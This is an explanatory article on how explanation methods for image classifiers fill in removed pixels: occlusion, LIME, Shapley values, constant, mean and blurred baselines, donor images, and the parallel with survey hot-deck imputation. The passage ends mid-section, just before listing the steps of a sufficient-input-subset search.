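# How removed pixels are replaced when explaining image classifiers

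## What does it mean to remove a pixel from an image?

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, say 0.90 for "dog" and 0.04 for "wolf". Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of learned parameters, and no one can tell from reading the parameters why a particular photograph was classified as a dog. Many explanation methods investigate this by hiding part of the image, running the classifier again, and measuring how much the score changes. If the "dog" score drops sharply when the animal's head is hidden, the head mattered to the prediction. The result is usually an attribution, a score for each pixel or region that measures how much it contributed.

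In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) counted 26 published methods that explain a model by removing features (individual inputs, such as pixels), some for images and some for other data. Three choices define each method: how it removes features, which behaviour of the model it tracks, and how it condenses the measurements into an explanation. Removal is awkward with images because something has to go where the hidden pixels were. This replacement is also called the baseline, the mask value, the fill or the imputation.

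### Overwriting instead of deleting

Removing a pixel from an image means overwriting it with other values, because a classifier needs a value for every pixel. A typical classifier takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. Each of the 50,176 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value, so the input is a list of 150,528 numbers. The network uses every number in its calculations, and none can be set to "no value". Setting a pixel's values to zero makes it black or some middle tone, depending on how the software scales the pixels.

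One could avoid overwriting pixels by training a separate classifier for every possible set of visible pixels, but the number of sets doubles with each additional pixel. Engineers can also modify a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, so that it suppresses the hidden patches. For an ordinary classifier that is already trained, one still has to overwrite the pixels.

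Some notation makes the operation exact. Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score for one chosen class on the image $x$. Let $D$ be the set of all pixels, $S$ the set of kept pixels, and $\bar S$ the removed region, meaning the pixels whose original values the experimenter hides from the model. Write $x_S$ for the original values of the kept pixels and $r_{\bar S}$ for the replacement. The altered input $(x_S, r_{\bar S})$ is again a complete image: pixel $i$ has its old value $x_i$ if it belongs to $S$, and the new value $r_i$ if it does not. The quantity that the experiment yields is the drop,

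$$f(x) - f(x_S, r_{\bar S}).$$

Ideally, we would have a function $F(x_S)$ that depends only on the kept pixels. Covert and colleagues call this a subset function and require it to give the same value for any two images that agree on $S$. The classifier $f$ does not come with such a function, so we have to construct one from $f$ by choosing replacements for the removed pixels. Different rules for choosing them generally produce different functions. Blurring, a popular way of hiding part of a photograph, does not meet Covert and colleagues' condition because the blurred region still depends on the pixels underneath. For instance, a mountain is large enough to remain visible after blurring.

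### Occlusion, step by step

The simplest method of the group is occlusion, which goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013). Zeiler and Fergus covered one part of the image at a time with a grey square and monitored the classifier's output to find out whether it locates the object in a picture or relies on the surroundings.

Take a 224 by 224 photograph of a dog and cut it into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. This gives 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. With a constant replacement, meaning one fixed colour such as grey, the procedure runs as follows (the scores are invented for illustration):

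1. Run the classifier on the untouched image and note the score for "dog", say 0.90.
2. Paint the 256 pixels of the first patch grey, leave the other 195 patches alone, and run the classifier again. If the score is now 0.55, the patch gets an attribution of 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35.
3. Restore that patch, paint the next one, and carry on until every patch has had its turn.
4. Lay the 196 drops out in a 14 by 14 grid and colour each cell by its size. The result is a heat map.

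The procedure takes 197 runs of the classifier, one for the original image and one for each patch. A drop can be negative. If painting over a patch of carpet raises the score to 0.92, that patch gets −0.02, which is usually taken to mean that the carpet counted against "dog".

The details vary from paper to paper. The loop in *Occlusion Sensitivity Analysis with Augmentation Subspace Perturbation in Deep Feature Space* (2023) records the relative drop, which for the first patch would be 0.35 / 0.90, or about 0.39, and then rescales the finished map. In *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), Samek, Montavon and colleagues slid a 32 by 32 square in steps of 16 pixels, so neighbouring positions overlapped. Zhou and colleagues had replaced the grey square with a patch of random pixel values by 2014, according to *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional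 Neural Networks* (2016).

Occlusion needs only the model's output, so it works even on a classifier that runs on someone else's server. It is slow, though. For a 224 by 224 image, patches of 8 by 8 pixels would mean 784 altered images, and single pixels 50,176. The choice of replacement also affects the number of runs. A fixed colour takes one run per patch, but a random replacement is best averaged over several draws. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, ten draws per patch bring the total to 1,961 runs, including one on the original image.

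### Hiding many regions at once: LIME and Shapley values

Removing one patch at a time can miss regions that matter to the classifier. Suppose the classifier needs to see one of the dog's ears, but either is enough. Covering one ear barely changes the output because the other is still visible, so both ears get attributions near zero. A method has to hide several regions together to detect this dependence.

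LIME (short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations") removes parts of an image at random. It divides the image into superpixels, groups of neighbouring pixels that it removes or keeps together. It makes many copies of the image, each with a different random selection of superpixels painted over, and runs the classifier on all of them. It then fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output for each copy by adding a constant to the coefficients of the superpixels that the copy keeps. Each superpixel's coefficient is its attribution. The fit weights each copy and usually includes a penalty that pushes small coefficients to zero.

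Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. The regions of the image are the members, and the value of a set of regions is the score that the classifier gives when only those regions are visible, $v(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$. For an image with $d$ regions, and with $D$ now standing for the set of regions, the Shapley value of region $i$ is

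$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \subseteq D\setminus\{i\}} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big[\,v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\,\big].$$

The term in brackets is the change in score when region $i$ is added to the set $S$. The formula averages this change over all sets of a given size, and then over all sizes.

A three-player game in *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (Gevaert and Saeys, 2024) can be treated as an image with three regions. With nothing visible, the score is 0. Alone, regions 1, 2 and 3 score 1, 2 and 4. Regions 1 and 2 together score 3, regions 1 and 3 score 5, regions 2 and 3 score 7, and the full image scores 8. The Shapley value gives the three regions 1, 2.5 and 4.5, which add up to 8. Occlusion, which measures how much the score drops when one region is removed from the full image, gives them 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 9. The totals differ because regions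 2 and 3 score one point more together than the sum of their separate scores. Occlusion gives each of them the full extra point, while the Shapley value splits it between them.

An exact calculation needs the value of every set of regions. For 196 patches there are about $10^{59}$ sets, so practical versions such as KernelSHAP sample some of them and fit a linear model, as LIME does. Covert and colleagues show that, without the penalty, the same linear fit yields occlusion, Shapley values and several other attributions, depending only on how the altered images are weighted.

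The replacement matters more for Shapley values than for occlusion. In the occlusion example, each altered image is more than 99 per cent original. The Shapley formula gives every set size the same total weight, so the average altered image has lost about half of its regions, and some have lost nearly all. The Shapley values also always sum to $v(D) - v(\emptyset)$, the score of the full image minus the score of an image that consists entirely of replacement. The choice of replacement therefore determines the total divided among the regions.

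### The deletion test

Researchers also use removal to evaluate explanations. They have no reference list of the pixels a network used, so they test an explanation by running the network on altered images. The deletion test, also called pixel flipping, ranks pixels from most to least important according to their attribution. It replaces them in that order, a group at a time, leaving earlier replacements in place and recording the network's score after each step. The scores are then plotted against the share of pixels removed. If the attribution identified the right pixels, the curve should fall quickly, so a small area under it counts as a good result. An insertion test does the reverse, starting with an image made entirely of replacement pixels and gradually restoring the original.

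An explanation and the test used to evaluate it can thus both depend on replacing pixels. A replacement that distorts the classifier's scores may distort both, and an attribution method may look better just because it uses the same replacement as the test.

### Three families of replacement

Covert and colleagues list 14 ways of removing features. Several involve training new models or suit only tabular data, and most of the rest fall into three families when applied to images. Constant replacement fills the removed region with a fixed colour regardless of the image, as occlusion and the image version of LIME do. Marginal sampling draws the replacement from the dataset without regard to the kept pixels, for example by copying the region from another image. Hot-deck imputation in survey statistics similarly fills a missing answer with another respondent's. Conditional sampling draws the replacement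 from values that are plausible given the kept pixels, which in practice often means using a generative model to paint in the gap.

In symbols, with $X$ for an image drawn at random from the data, the three families compute

$$f(x_S, r_{\bar S}), \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad \mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S = x_S\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over many draws. Covert and colleagues connect them in a chain that starts from the conditional version. If the removed region were statistically independent of the kept pixels, conditional and marginal sampling would give the same answer. If the classifier were linear as well, averaging its scores over many donor images would give the same answer as a single run with the mean colour at each pixel. Neither assumption is anywhere near true of photographs and neural networks. Neighbouring pixels depend on each other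 heavily, and a linear classifier would hardly need these methods. Still, the chain gives the mean colour some justification as a crude stand-in for the other two, and it names what has to go wrong for the three to disagree.

### Lost content and added content

Covert and colleagues trace the logic of removing pixels to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that differ in only one circumstance and attributes the difference in outcome to that circumstance. An altered image does not quite fit this method because it both lacks the removed content and contains a replacement, and either change can lower the classifier's score.

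To see the problem, imagine a score $F^*(x_S)$ that the classifier would give if the removed content were absent and nothing had taken its place. Then

$$f(x) - f(x_S, r_{\bar S}) = \big[f(x) - F^*(x_S)\big] + \big[F^*(x_S) - f(x_S, r_{\bar S})\big].$$

The first bracket is the effect of losing the content, which an attribution is supposed to measure, and the second is the effect of adding the replacement. The experiment measures only their sum. The two effects can reinforce each other, or they can cancel and leave an important patch with an attribution near zero. More measurements of the same kind will not separate them, because an ordinary classifier has no $F^*$, and defining one requires first deciding what "absent" should mean.

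A medical case suggests how large the second bracket can get. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, trained a vision transformer to detect tumours in brain scans. It correctly classified one scan as "tumor", but its answer changed to "healthy" when they blacked out patches that did not contain the tumour. A single scan cannot rule out that the classifier was using the surrounding tissue, but the shift towards "healthy" appeared across the dataset, and it persisted when the masks spared the central patches, where a tumour is most likely to be. Such a systematic shift is called missingness bias.

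The clearest evidence comes from images in which every pixel has been replaced. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin et al., 2025) argues that a classifier should give nearly equal scores to every class for such an image. For most of the replacements examined, the classifier instead confidently picked particular classes, and that confidence could not have come from the content of a photograph.

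Partly replaced images are harder to judge because they are often out-of-distribution, meaning unlike anything the model was trained on. Picard and colleagues cite Hooker and colleagues' argument that a fall in performance on such images may reflect the unfamiliar input as much as the missing information. Sridhar and colleagues found that this bias grows with the share of the image masked, so it affects occlusion with small patches less than Shapley values or the later steps of a deletion test.

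## What happens when the removed pixels are painted black, grey or the mean colour?

Painting the removed region a single colour is the oldest replacement method and takes the least computation. It needs no other images and no second model. Zeiler and Fergus used grey. *REVEX* (Gaya-Morey, Buades-Rubio and colleagues, 2024) describes how later methods used other single colours. RISE uses black. It hides random parts of an image thousands of times and scores each area by the average prediction when that area is visible. LIME uses the average colour of the region it hides, partly because flat black or grey may have been rare in the classifier's training images. Fong and Vedaldi blurred the region instead.

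Papers often report the replacement colour in a single word, such as "mean" or "zero". Both words are ambiguous, and their different meanings can lead to very different heat maps.

### Four colours called "the mean"

| Replacement | Pixels averaged | Result | Depends on the hidden pixels? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset mean colour | All pixels of all training images | One colour for every image | No |
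| Mean image | Pixels at the same position in all training images | A colour for each position, the same for every image | No |
| Image mean | All pixels of the image being explained | One colour per image | Yes, slightly |
| Superpixel mean | Pixels of the hidden superpixel | One colour per superpixel | Yes, entirely |

Suppose the photograph shows a white dog on snow, and the experimenter hides one superpixel, a patch of snow in the top left corner. The snow has a brightness of about 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. With invented but plausible numbers, a patch filled with the dataset mean colour would have a brightness of 0.45, which is dark grey against the white snow. With the mean image, it might be 0.55, because many photographs have sky at the top. With the mean of this photograph, it might be 0.80. The superpixel's own mean is 0.94, so a patch filled with that would still look like snow.

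The last column of the table matters because Covert and colleagues require the result to depend only on the kept pixels. The dataset mean colour and the mean image meet this condition. The image mean narrowly fails because the removed pixels contribute to the average, and averaging only the kept pixels would fix that. The superpixel mean fails badly because it replaces the removed pixels with their own average colour.

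Descriptions of LIME differ on which colour it uses because the colour is a setting. By default, LIME fills each hidden superpixel with that superpixel's own mean colour, according to *What does LIME really see in images*, but the user can choose a specific colour instead. The replacement is therefore strictly constant only when the user picks a colour. Two LIME heat maps of the same photograph may use quite different replacements, and readers can't tell which was used if a paper reports only "LIME".

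### What colour is zero?

Image software usually stores each colour channel as a whole number from 0 to 255 and divides by 255 to get a value $v$ between 0 and 1. Most pipelines for ImageNet, the photograph collection on which many classifiers are trained, then normalise each channel by subtracting its mean over the dataset and dividing by its standard deviation:

$$z = \frac{v - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

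For the red channel the usual constants are $\mu = 0.485$ and $\sigma = 0.229$. A black pixel has $v = 0$, so the network receives

$$z = \frac{0 - 0.485}{0.229} \approx -2.12,$$

and a white pixel arrives as about 2.25. A value of $z = 0$ corresponds to $v = 0.485$, or 124 on the scale from 0 to 255. The usual means for green and blue are 0.456 and 0.406. Zero in all three channels is therefore the colour (124, 116, 104), a slightly brownish grey.

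Setting the removed pixels to zero makes them black if it is done before normalisation, but the dataset's mean colour if it is done afterwards. The code runs and produces a plausible heat map in both cases, so it is easy to use the wrong colour without noticing. Some networks scale their inputs from −1 to 1, which makes zero a mid-grey. Methods that multiply the image by a mask of values between 0 and 1 have the same problem. Multiplying raw pixel values by 0.3 darkens them, while multiplying normalised values by 0.3 fades them towards the mean colour.

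"Zero baseline" can mean different things in different papers. *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (Morasso, Dolci and colleagues, 2025) reviews a comparison by Arras and colleagues in which the mean image and the channel means gave better attributions than zero. In a pipeline that normalises images by subtracting the channel means, zero and the channel means would have been the same replacement.

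### Regions that already match the replacement

Any fixed colour has a blind spot. If every pixel in the removed region already has the replacement colour, then $(x_S, r_{\bar S})$ is the original image, and the drop is

$$f(x) - f(x_S, r_{\bar S}) = f(x) - f(x) = 0.$$

If a region already has the replacement colour, removing it leaves the image unchanged, so its attribution is exactly zero however heavily the classifier relies on it. With a black replacement, for example, a dog's black nose gets zero attribution. Shapley values do not fix this, because they average the effects of adding the region to different sets of visible regions, and each of those effects is zero.

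Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, demonstrated the problem with integrated gradients, a method that does not cut holes in the image but fades the whole of it in from a baseline. Let $r$ be a complete baseline image, for instance an all-black one. The attribution of pixel value $i$ is

$$\phi_i = (x_i - r_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha .$$

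The network receives the baseline at $\alpha = 0$, the photograph at $\alpha = 1$, and a blend of the two in between. The derivative measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in that pixel value, and the integral adds up these responses along the path (Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 steps). The attributions sum to $f(x) - f(r)$, so the baseline determines their total, as it does for Shapley values.

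The factor in front, $x_i - r_i$, causes the blind spot. It is zero for a pixel that matches the baseline and small for one that nearly does. Integrated gradients is therefore worse than occlusion in one respect, because with a black baseline a dark grey pixel also loses most of its attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues show a killer whale, correctly classified by the ImageNet network Inception V4, whose black parts get almost no attribution with a black baseline. Choosing another colour only moves the blind spot to that colour. They also give a medical example, in which a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous and a patient has a blood sugar of zero. With a baseline of zero, blood sugar gets no attribution, although a level of zero would be fatal.

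A drop of zero correctly shows that the score would not change if the region were black, but I don't think it shows whether the classifier used the region. The result can be defended on the grounds that a baseline is supposed to represent absence, and a method should not credit an absent feature. The researchers who introduced integrated gradients acknowledged this blind spot, and Sturmfels and colleagues regard it as central to what a baseline is. However, black is also an ordinary colour. According to Morasso and colleagues, Ancona and colleagues pointed out that a baseline has to be a possible input, so nothing distinguishes a real value from a placeholder.

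Sturmfels and colleagues tried a baseline that no pixel can match, replacing each pixel value with the allowed value furthest from it, so that dark values become white and light ones black. Every value then differs from its baseline by at least half the scale. But this baseline is close to a high-contrast negative of the photograph, in which the whale would still be recognisable, so it hardly represents missing information. Random noise hides the picture, but some pixels match it by chance, so the results need to be averaged over many draws. Averaging over several fixed colours would also remove the exact zeros that pixels get when they match the baseline, though Sturmfels and colleagues see no natural way to choose the colours.

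### Turning black into white

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 9,600 photographs. One version of the data had a light, translucent watermark on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats, another had it on half of each, and a third had no watermarks. They then divided the average attribution per pixel in the watermarked area by the average across the whole image. The ratio was around 2 when the test image had the watermark and around 1 when it did not, whether or not the watermark had been a useful clue in training.

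Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with the colour encoding inverted, so that 0 stood for the lightest value and 1 for the darkest. The pictures were unchanged, and networks trained on the new encoding classified them about as well, but the attributions changed. With a baseline of zero, Gradient SHAP, a method related to integrated gradients, now gave the watermark less attribution than the same area received without it. Integrated gradients, at its library's default settings, did the same for networks trained on images with watermarks and showed no visible shift for the others.

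Clark and colleagues conclude that these methods respond to raw pixel values. With a baseline of zero, that is hard to distinguish from blindness to the baseline colour, because $x_i - 0$ is $x_i$. Inverting the encoding changed the zero baseline from black to white, which is close to the colour of a light watermark. The baseline cannot fully explain the reversal, though, because the results also reversed for one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the score backwards through the network and takes no baseline image. They did not reverse for another variant or for deconvolution. Clark and colleagues deliberately kept the default settings. Setting the baseline to 1 under the inverted encoding would make it black again and show how much of the reversal it caused. None of the five methods hides regions, so the experiment bears on occlusion only by analogy.

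### A superpixel's own mean hides very little

By default, LIME fills each removed superpixel with that superpixel's average colour. This avoids the problem of a single fill colour, which hides the effect of removing any region that already has that colour, but it hides the effect of removing any region of uniform colour. Clear sky, snow and an out-of-focus background all look much like their own average, so replacing them barely changes the image.

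In *Towards Faithful and Meaningful Interpretable Representations*, Sokol and Flach (2020) used a classifier that recognised an Eskimo dog in one image with a probability of 83 per cent. When they filled every superpixel but one with its own mean colour, the probability was still 77 per cent. When they filled the same superpixels with black, it was 9 per cent.

They then ran a larger test on 100 ImageNet photographs with Inception v3, a widely used network at the time. They divided each photograph into 5, 10, 15, 20, 30 or 40 superpixels and hid progressively more of them, from none to all, with 20 random selections at each step. They compared eight ways of colouring the hidden superpixels: black, white, red, green, blue, pink, a random colour for each superpixel, and each superpixel's own mean colour. They measured the squared difference between the probability of the original top class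 before and after hiding, averaged over images and selections. For the Eskimo dog, the squared difference is $(0.83 - 0.77)^2 \approx 0.004$ with the mean colours and $(0.83 - 0.09)^2 \approx 0.55$ with black.

The six fixed colours and the random colours produced similar curves. The superpixel's own mean changed the predictions less than any of them, and the gap widened as the superpixels became smaller. A standard identity explains why. Let $\bar x$ be the mean of one colour channel over the image, $\bar x_k$ its mean over superpixel $k$, and $n_k$ the number of pixels in that superpixel. The total variation in the image splits into two parts:

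$$\sum_i (x_i - \bar x)^2 = \sum_k n_k(\bar x_k - \bar x)^2 + \sum_k \sum_{i \in k} (x_i - \bar x_k)^2 .$$

Replacing every superpixel with its own mean deletes only the variation within superpixels, which is the double sum on the right. The variation between superpixels remains, so the result looks like a mosaic of the original picture. Smaller superpixels are more uniform, so replacing them deletes less, and if each superpixel is a single pixel, the picture doesn't change.

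Sokol and Flach also suggest edges as an explanation. Segmentation algorithms tend to cut along the outlines of objects, and those outlines stay visible when neighbouring superpixels have different mean colours. Edges alone probably do not explain the result, since random colours also leave visible boundaries between superpixels but changed the predictions about as much as a single colour did. The mosaic of mean colours also keeps roughly the right colours in the right places.

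Sokol and Flach interpret a larger change in the prediction as a sign that more information has been removed. This is safe for the own-mean filling, where the network still recognises the dog with a probability of 77 per cent. It is less safe for black, because the fall to 9 per cent reflects both the loss of the dog and any effect of the black area itself. Red, green and pink give similar curves, but the measure averages over many images and follows only one class, so these colours can still rank the regions of a particular photograph differently. Sokol and Flach note that a fixed colour is neutral only if the model associates it with none of its classes. Picard and colleagues later found that classifiers confidently assign classes to images whose pixels have all been replaced, which suggests that this condition often isn't met.

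### Blurring

Blur works much like a superpixel's own mean, with a moving window in place of a fixed region. Each new value is a weighted average of the old value and its neighbours,

$$r_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\,x_j, \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1,$$

and the weights usually fall off with distance. A pixel in a smooth area barely changes, while one on a whisker or in a patch of fur changes a great deal. Sturmfels and colleagues accordingly warn that a blurred baseline favours fine detail: pixels that resemble their neighbours may get less attribution than pixels that stand out. A classifier that recognised a beach by its broad bands of blue and yellow could rely on them heavily, and a light blur would leave them in place.

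The width of the blur window controls how much of the image's content remains. A narrow window leaves the picture recognisable, while a very wide one flattens it towards the image's average colour. Blur then works almost like a constant replacement and can miss the importance of pixels already close to that colour. No width removes all content without introducing a flat colour. Blur still avoids hard-edged rectangles, and people easily understand a blurred area as missing information, which is part of its appeal to Sturmfels and colleagues. It suits the narrower question of whether the classifier needs the fine detail in a region.

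### Confident with 95 per cent of the pixels masked

A classifier can also be surprisingly unaffected when a constant colour replaces almost all of a photograph. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) searched each image in CIFAR-10, a ten-class set of 32 by 32 pixel images, for a small set of pixels that would keep the network's confidence high. The search masks each remaining pixel in turn, permanently removes the one whose masking lowers confidence least, and repeats. They kept the last 5 per cent, about 51 of 1,024 pixels, and set the rest to zero after normalisation, which is the dataset's mean colour.

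Networks trained on ordinary images classified these remnants about as accurately as the full images. Their average confidence was slightly higher on the remnants, by 0.035, 0.016 and 0.012 for the three networks tested. Four people shown a sample of 100 remnants of the same kind identified 19.2 per cent correctly, where guessing would give 10 per cent. With half of the pixels visible, they identified only 68.2 per cent.

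Carter and colleagues call this overinterpretation and attribute it to the data. They think the networks have learned statistical patterns in CIFAR-10 that are real and predictive but meaningless to people. Alternatively, the mask may have helped create the evidence. Fifty-one scattered pixels on a flat grey field have sharp contrasts that were not in the photograph. The search also tries roughly half a million maskings per image, all with the same grey, so it could find pixels that support the prediction only against that grey.

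The supplement contains several controls. Carter and colleagues tested the networks on CIFAR-10.1, a separately collected set of 2,000 images, with either the selected pixels or an equal number of random ones:

| Network | Full images | Selected 5% of pixels | Random 5% of pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20 | 84.0% | 82.8% | 10.0% |
| ResNet18 | 88.9% | 89.4% | 10.1% |
| VGG16 | 86.2% | 86.5% | 9.8% |

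When random pixels are shown on grey, the networks do no better than chance, so the grey does not supply the right answer by itself. Inflated confidence does not fully explain the effect either. After ResNet18 was recalibrated so that its confidence matched its accuracy more closely, the pixels needed for 99 per cent confidence grew only from 2.5 to 3.5 per cent of the image.

The main argument that the selected pixels contain real patterns comes from retraining. New networks trained only on these pixels were about as accurate as networks trained and tested on full images, while networks trained on random pixels were much less accurate, at about 40 per cent on CIFAR-10.1. A new network can adapt to the grey during training, so the selected pixels must contain something related to the class.

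However, the selection itself may add information, because the search uses the first network's predicted class to decide which pixels stay. The positions and colours of the remaining pixels can therefore encode that network's prediction. The supplement's results for mixed architectures fit this explanation, since accuracy depended more on which network chose the pixels than on which was trained on them. Networks of two other designs both reached 94.9 per cent on CIFAR-10 when trained on pixels chosen by a ResNet18, but only about 92.5 per cent on pixels chosen by a ResNet20.

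The remnants also transfer poorly between networks without retraining, which counts against reading them simply as class evidence. One ResNet18 classified its own remnants with 94.8 per cent accuracy, but a second ResNet18, trained on the same data from a different random start, classified them with only 25.8 per cent accuracy. Carter and colleagues infer that many different patterns in the data suffice for classification and that each network learns its own. But patterns tailored to one network's response to grey would also fail to transfer. The experiment does reveal a fault in the models, since a good classifier would not assign 99 per cent confidence to an image that people cannot recognise. It does not show whether the model relies on the same pixels in the intact photograph, and none of these controls changes the mask colour. Refilling the masked area with black or white, while keeping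 the selected pixels, would show how far the confidence depends on the grey.

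## What does taking pixels from other images share with hot-deck imputation?

A fixed replacement colour can't hide pixels that already have that colour, such as a dog's black nose when the replacement is black. Pixels copied from another photograph in the dataset, called a donor image, will match the nose only by chance, and the next donor will probably differ. Hot-deck imputation similarly fills gaps in questionnaires with other respondents' answers, and some of what survey statisticians learned about badly chosen donors applies to photographs too.

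### Filling in a skipped question

Suppose a 42-year-old nurse answers every question in a household survey except the one about her income. A statistician finds another nurse in her forties who did answer and copies that income into the gap. *A Review of Hot Deck Imputation for Survey Non-response* (Andridge and Little, 2010) calls the woman who skipped the question the recipient, the woman who supplies the figure the donor, and everyone who could have supplied it the donor pool. The term "hot deck" dates from when survey data were stored on punch cards, and it referred to the deck the machine was processing at the time, which included the donors' cards. A cold deck held data from an earlier survey or another source.

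Statisticians often divide the pool into imputation classes, groups of people who share recorded characteristics such as age band, sex and occupation. The US Census Bureau developed the classic hot deck for its Current Population Survey, which has about 100 classes for filling in employment status and many thousands for earnings. Finer classes give closer donors, but some classes may have no donors. Andridge and Little mention a version with 11,520 classes, some of which contain people who skipped the question but nobody who answered it. Statisticians usually fix this by dropping a characteristic or making its categories coarser.

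A random hot deck picks the donor at random from the recipient's class. A nearest-neighbour hot deck uses the respondent closest to the recipient by some distance measure, so the choice is not random. The Census Bureau's version works through the file in order and copies the latest answer from the same class. Sande (1979) points out in *A Personal View of Hot Deck Imputation Procedures* that two people in a row in the same class who are missing the same answer then receive the same value.

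It would be simpler to fill every gap with the average of the class. Neither Sande nor Andridge and Little count that as a hot deck, and it makes the data look more uniform than they are. Suppose 80 of the 100 people in a class state their income, and the variance of those 80 incomes is $s^2$. If the other 20 all get the average, they add nothing to the squared deviations but still count as people, so the variance becomes

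$$\frac{80\,s^2 + 20 \cdot 0}{100} = 0.8\,s^2 .$$

A standard deviation of 20,000 dollars would shrink to about 17,900. With 20 random donors from the class, the copied incomes vary around the average as much as real ones do, and the variance stays at $0.998\,s^2$ on average.

Preserving the spread of values means copying extreme values too. Sande reports that estimates from some hot decks vary more than estimates made by giving more weight to the people who answered, because the deck includes extreme records. She writes that "funny records are bad enough when they are real" and that copying them makes matters worse.

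### One donor for the region or one for each pixel

Most of the survey terms have a direct counterpart in images:

| Survey | Image |
|---|---|
| Recipient | Image being explained |
| Missing answers | Removed region |
| Recorded answers | Kept pixels |
| Donor | Donor image |
| Donor pool | In marginal sampling, the whole dataset |
| Imputation classes | In marginal sampling, none |

Marginal sampling is a random hot deck without classes. To remove a patch from a photograph of a dog, one draws a donor image at random, copies its pixels from the same position into the gap, and runs the classifier. One then repeats this with other donors and averages the scores. With $n$ donor images $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(n)}$, the result is

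$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} f\big(x_S,\, x^{(j)}_{\bar S}\big).$$

A survey statistician would find marginal sampling crude because, without imputation classes to group similar people, the nurse's missing income could be filled in with a schoolboy's or a surgeon's. Andridge and Little require the donor to resemble the recipient, so marginal sampling arguably lacks the defining feature of a hot deck. Choosing donor images that match the kept pixels would restore this feature, but it has its own difficulties.

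The removed region can also have more than one donor. Covert and colleagues distinguish KernelSHAP, which copies all removed features from the same donor, from Quantitative Input Influence, a method that draws each feature separately. In symbols, the replacement comes from

$$p(X_{\bar S}) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \prod_{i \in \bar S} p(X_i).$$

Survey offices face the same choice when somebody skips several questions. Sande describes how the Canadian census first tried to fill all of a person's gaps from one donor and filled them question by question only if that failed. Answers from different donors may contradict each other, and statistical offices run checks, known as edits, to catch impossible combinations. Andridge and Little give the example of a 45-year-old mother with a 40-year-old son. A single donor's answers fit together, but they may still clash with the answers the recipient did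 give.

In a photograph, neighbouring pixels are the answers that have to fit together. If two neighbours have the same mean, the same variance $\sigma^2$ and a correlation of $\rho$, their average squared difference is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(X_i - X_j)^2\big] = 2\sigma^2(1-\rho).$$

If pixel brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, has a standard deviation of 0.25 and neighbouring pixels in an image have a correlation of 0.95 (invented but plausible values), neighbours from the same donor typically differ by about 0.08. Neighbours from separate donors are uncorrelated and typically differ by about 0.35. A patch from a single donor therefore looks like a piece of a photograph of fur, grass or brickwork, while a patch with a separate donor for each pixel looks like television static.

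Filling a patch from a single donor image leaves breaks only at the patch's border. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 480 pairs of adjacent pixels, and another 64 pairs straddle its border. If each pixel comes from a separate donor, all 544 pairs join pixels from unrelated pictures, compared with only the 64 border pairs if one donor supplies the whole patch.

Drawing each pixel from a separate donor also loses much of the variety that makes sampling attractive. Each pixel still varies as much as it does in the dataset, but the average brightness of the patch hardly varies, because bright and dark pixels cancel. For 256 pixels, each with a standard deviation of 0.25, the standard deviation of the average is only $0.25/\sqrt{256} \approx 0.016$. Every such patch therefore looks roughly like the mean image with noise added, whereas a patch from a single donor can be as bright as sky or as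 dark as a doorway.

### A hidden pixel is not a missing answer

The statistician does not know the nurse's income, and it would be fine if the copied figure turned out to be exactly right. The experimenter, however, already knows the pixels and hides them on purpose. A replacement that reproduced them exactly would restore the original image and make every attribution zero, so accuracy cannot be the standard for a replacement in an explanation.

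Andridge and Little stress that surveys usually serve to estimate quantities for a whole population, such as means, correlations and regression coefficients, so accuracy for individuals is not the statistician's main concern either. A wrong income for one nurse matters little if the errors cancel out over thousands of people. An attribution concerns one photograph, so there are no other recipients whose errors could cancel out its own. One can only try more donors for the same photograph, which averages out the error from choosing donors at random but not an error that all donors share.

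The reasons for the gaps differ as well. *An Interdisciplinary and Cross-Task Review on Missing Data Imputation* (Fan, 2026) calls values "missing completely at random" if the gaps have nothing to do with the data. It calls them "missing at random" if the gaps depend only on recorded answers, for example when men withhold their weight more often than women, but heavy men do so no more often than light men. If heavy people were more likely to withhold their weight, the gaps would depend on the missing values themselves, which is the hardest case for a statistician.

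Occlusion resembles the first case, because the square's position doesn't depend on what the picture shows. Other methods come closer to the hardest case. A deletion test removes pixels according to their attribution, which itself depends on those pixels. Superpixels tend to follow the outlines of objects, so removing one can leave a hole in the shape of a dog, and filling that hole with grass from a donor leaves the dog's outline visible. A better donor would not help, because the information is in the shape of the hole.

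An odd combination of values can also have a larger effect in an image than in a survey. A survey office adds up the completed records, so one odd record shifts a total slightly. A classifier takes the completed image as a whole, with no edit rule to reject it first, and may respond strongly to one odd combination, such as a dog's body with a lampshade where the head was.

### Why Carter and colleagues preferred the mean

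Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *What made you do this?*, an earlier paper from the group that studied overinterpretation, took the idea of hot-deck imputation into the explanation of neural networks. They looked for sufficient input subsets: minimal sets of features that keep the model's score above a threshold $\tau$ when a mask hides everything else. For handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels they set $\tau$ to 0.7. The search runs in three steps:

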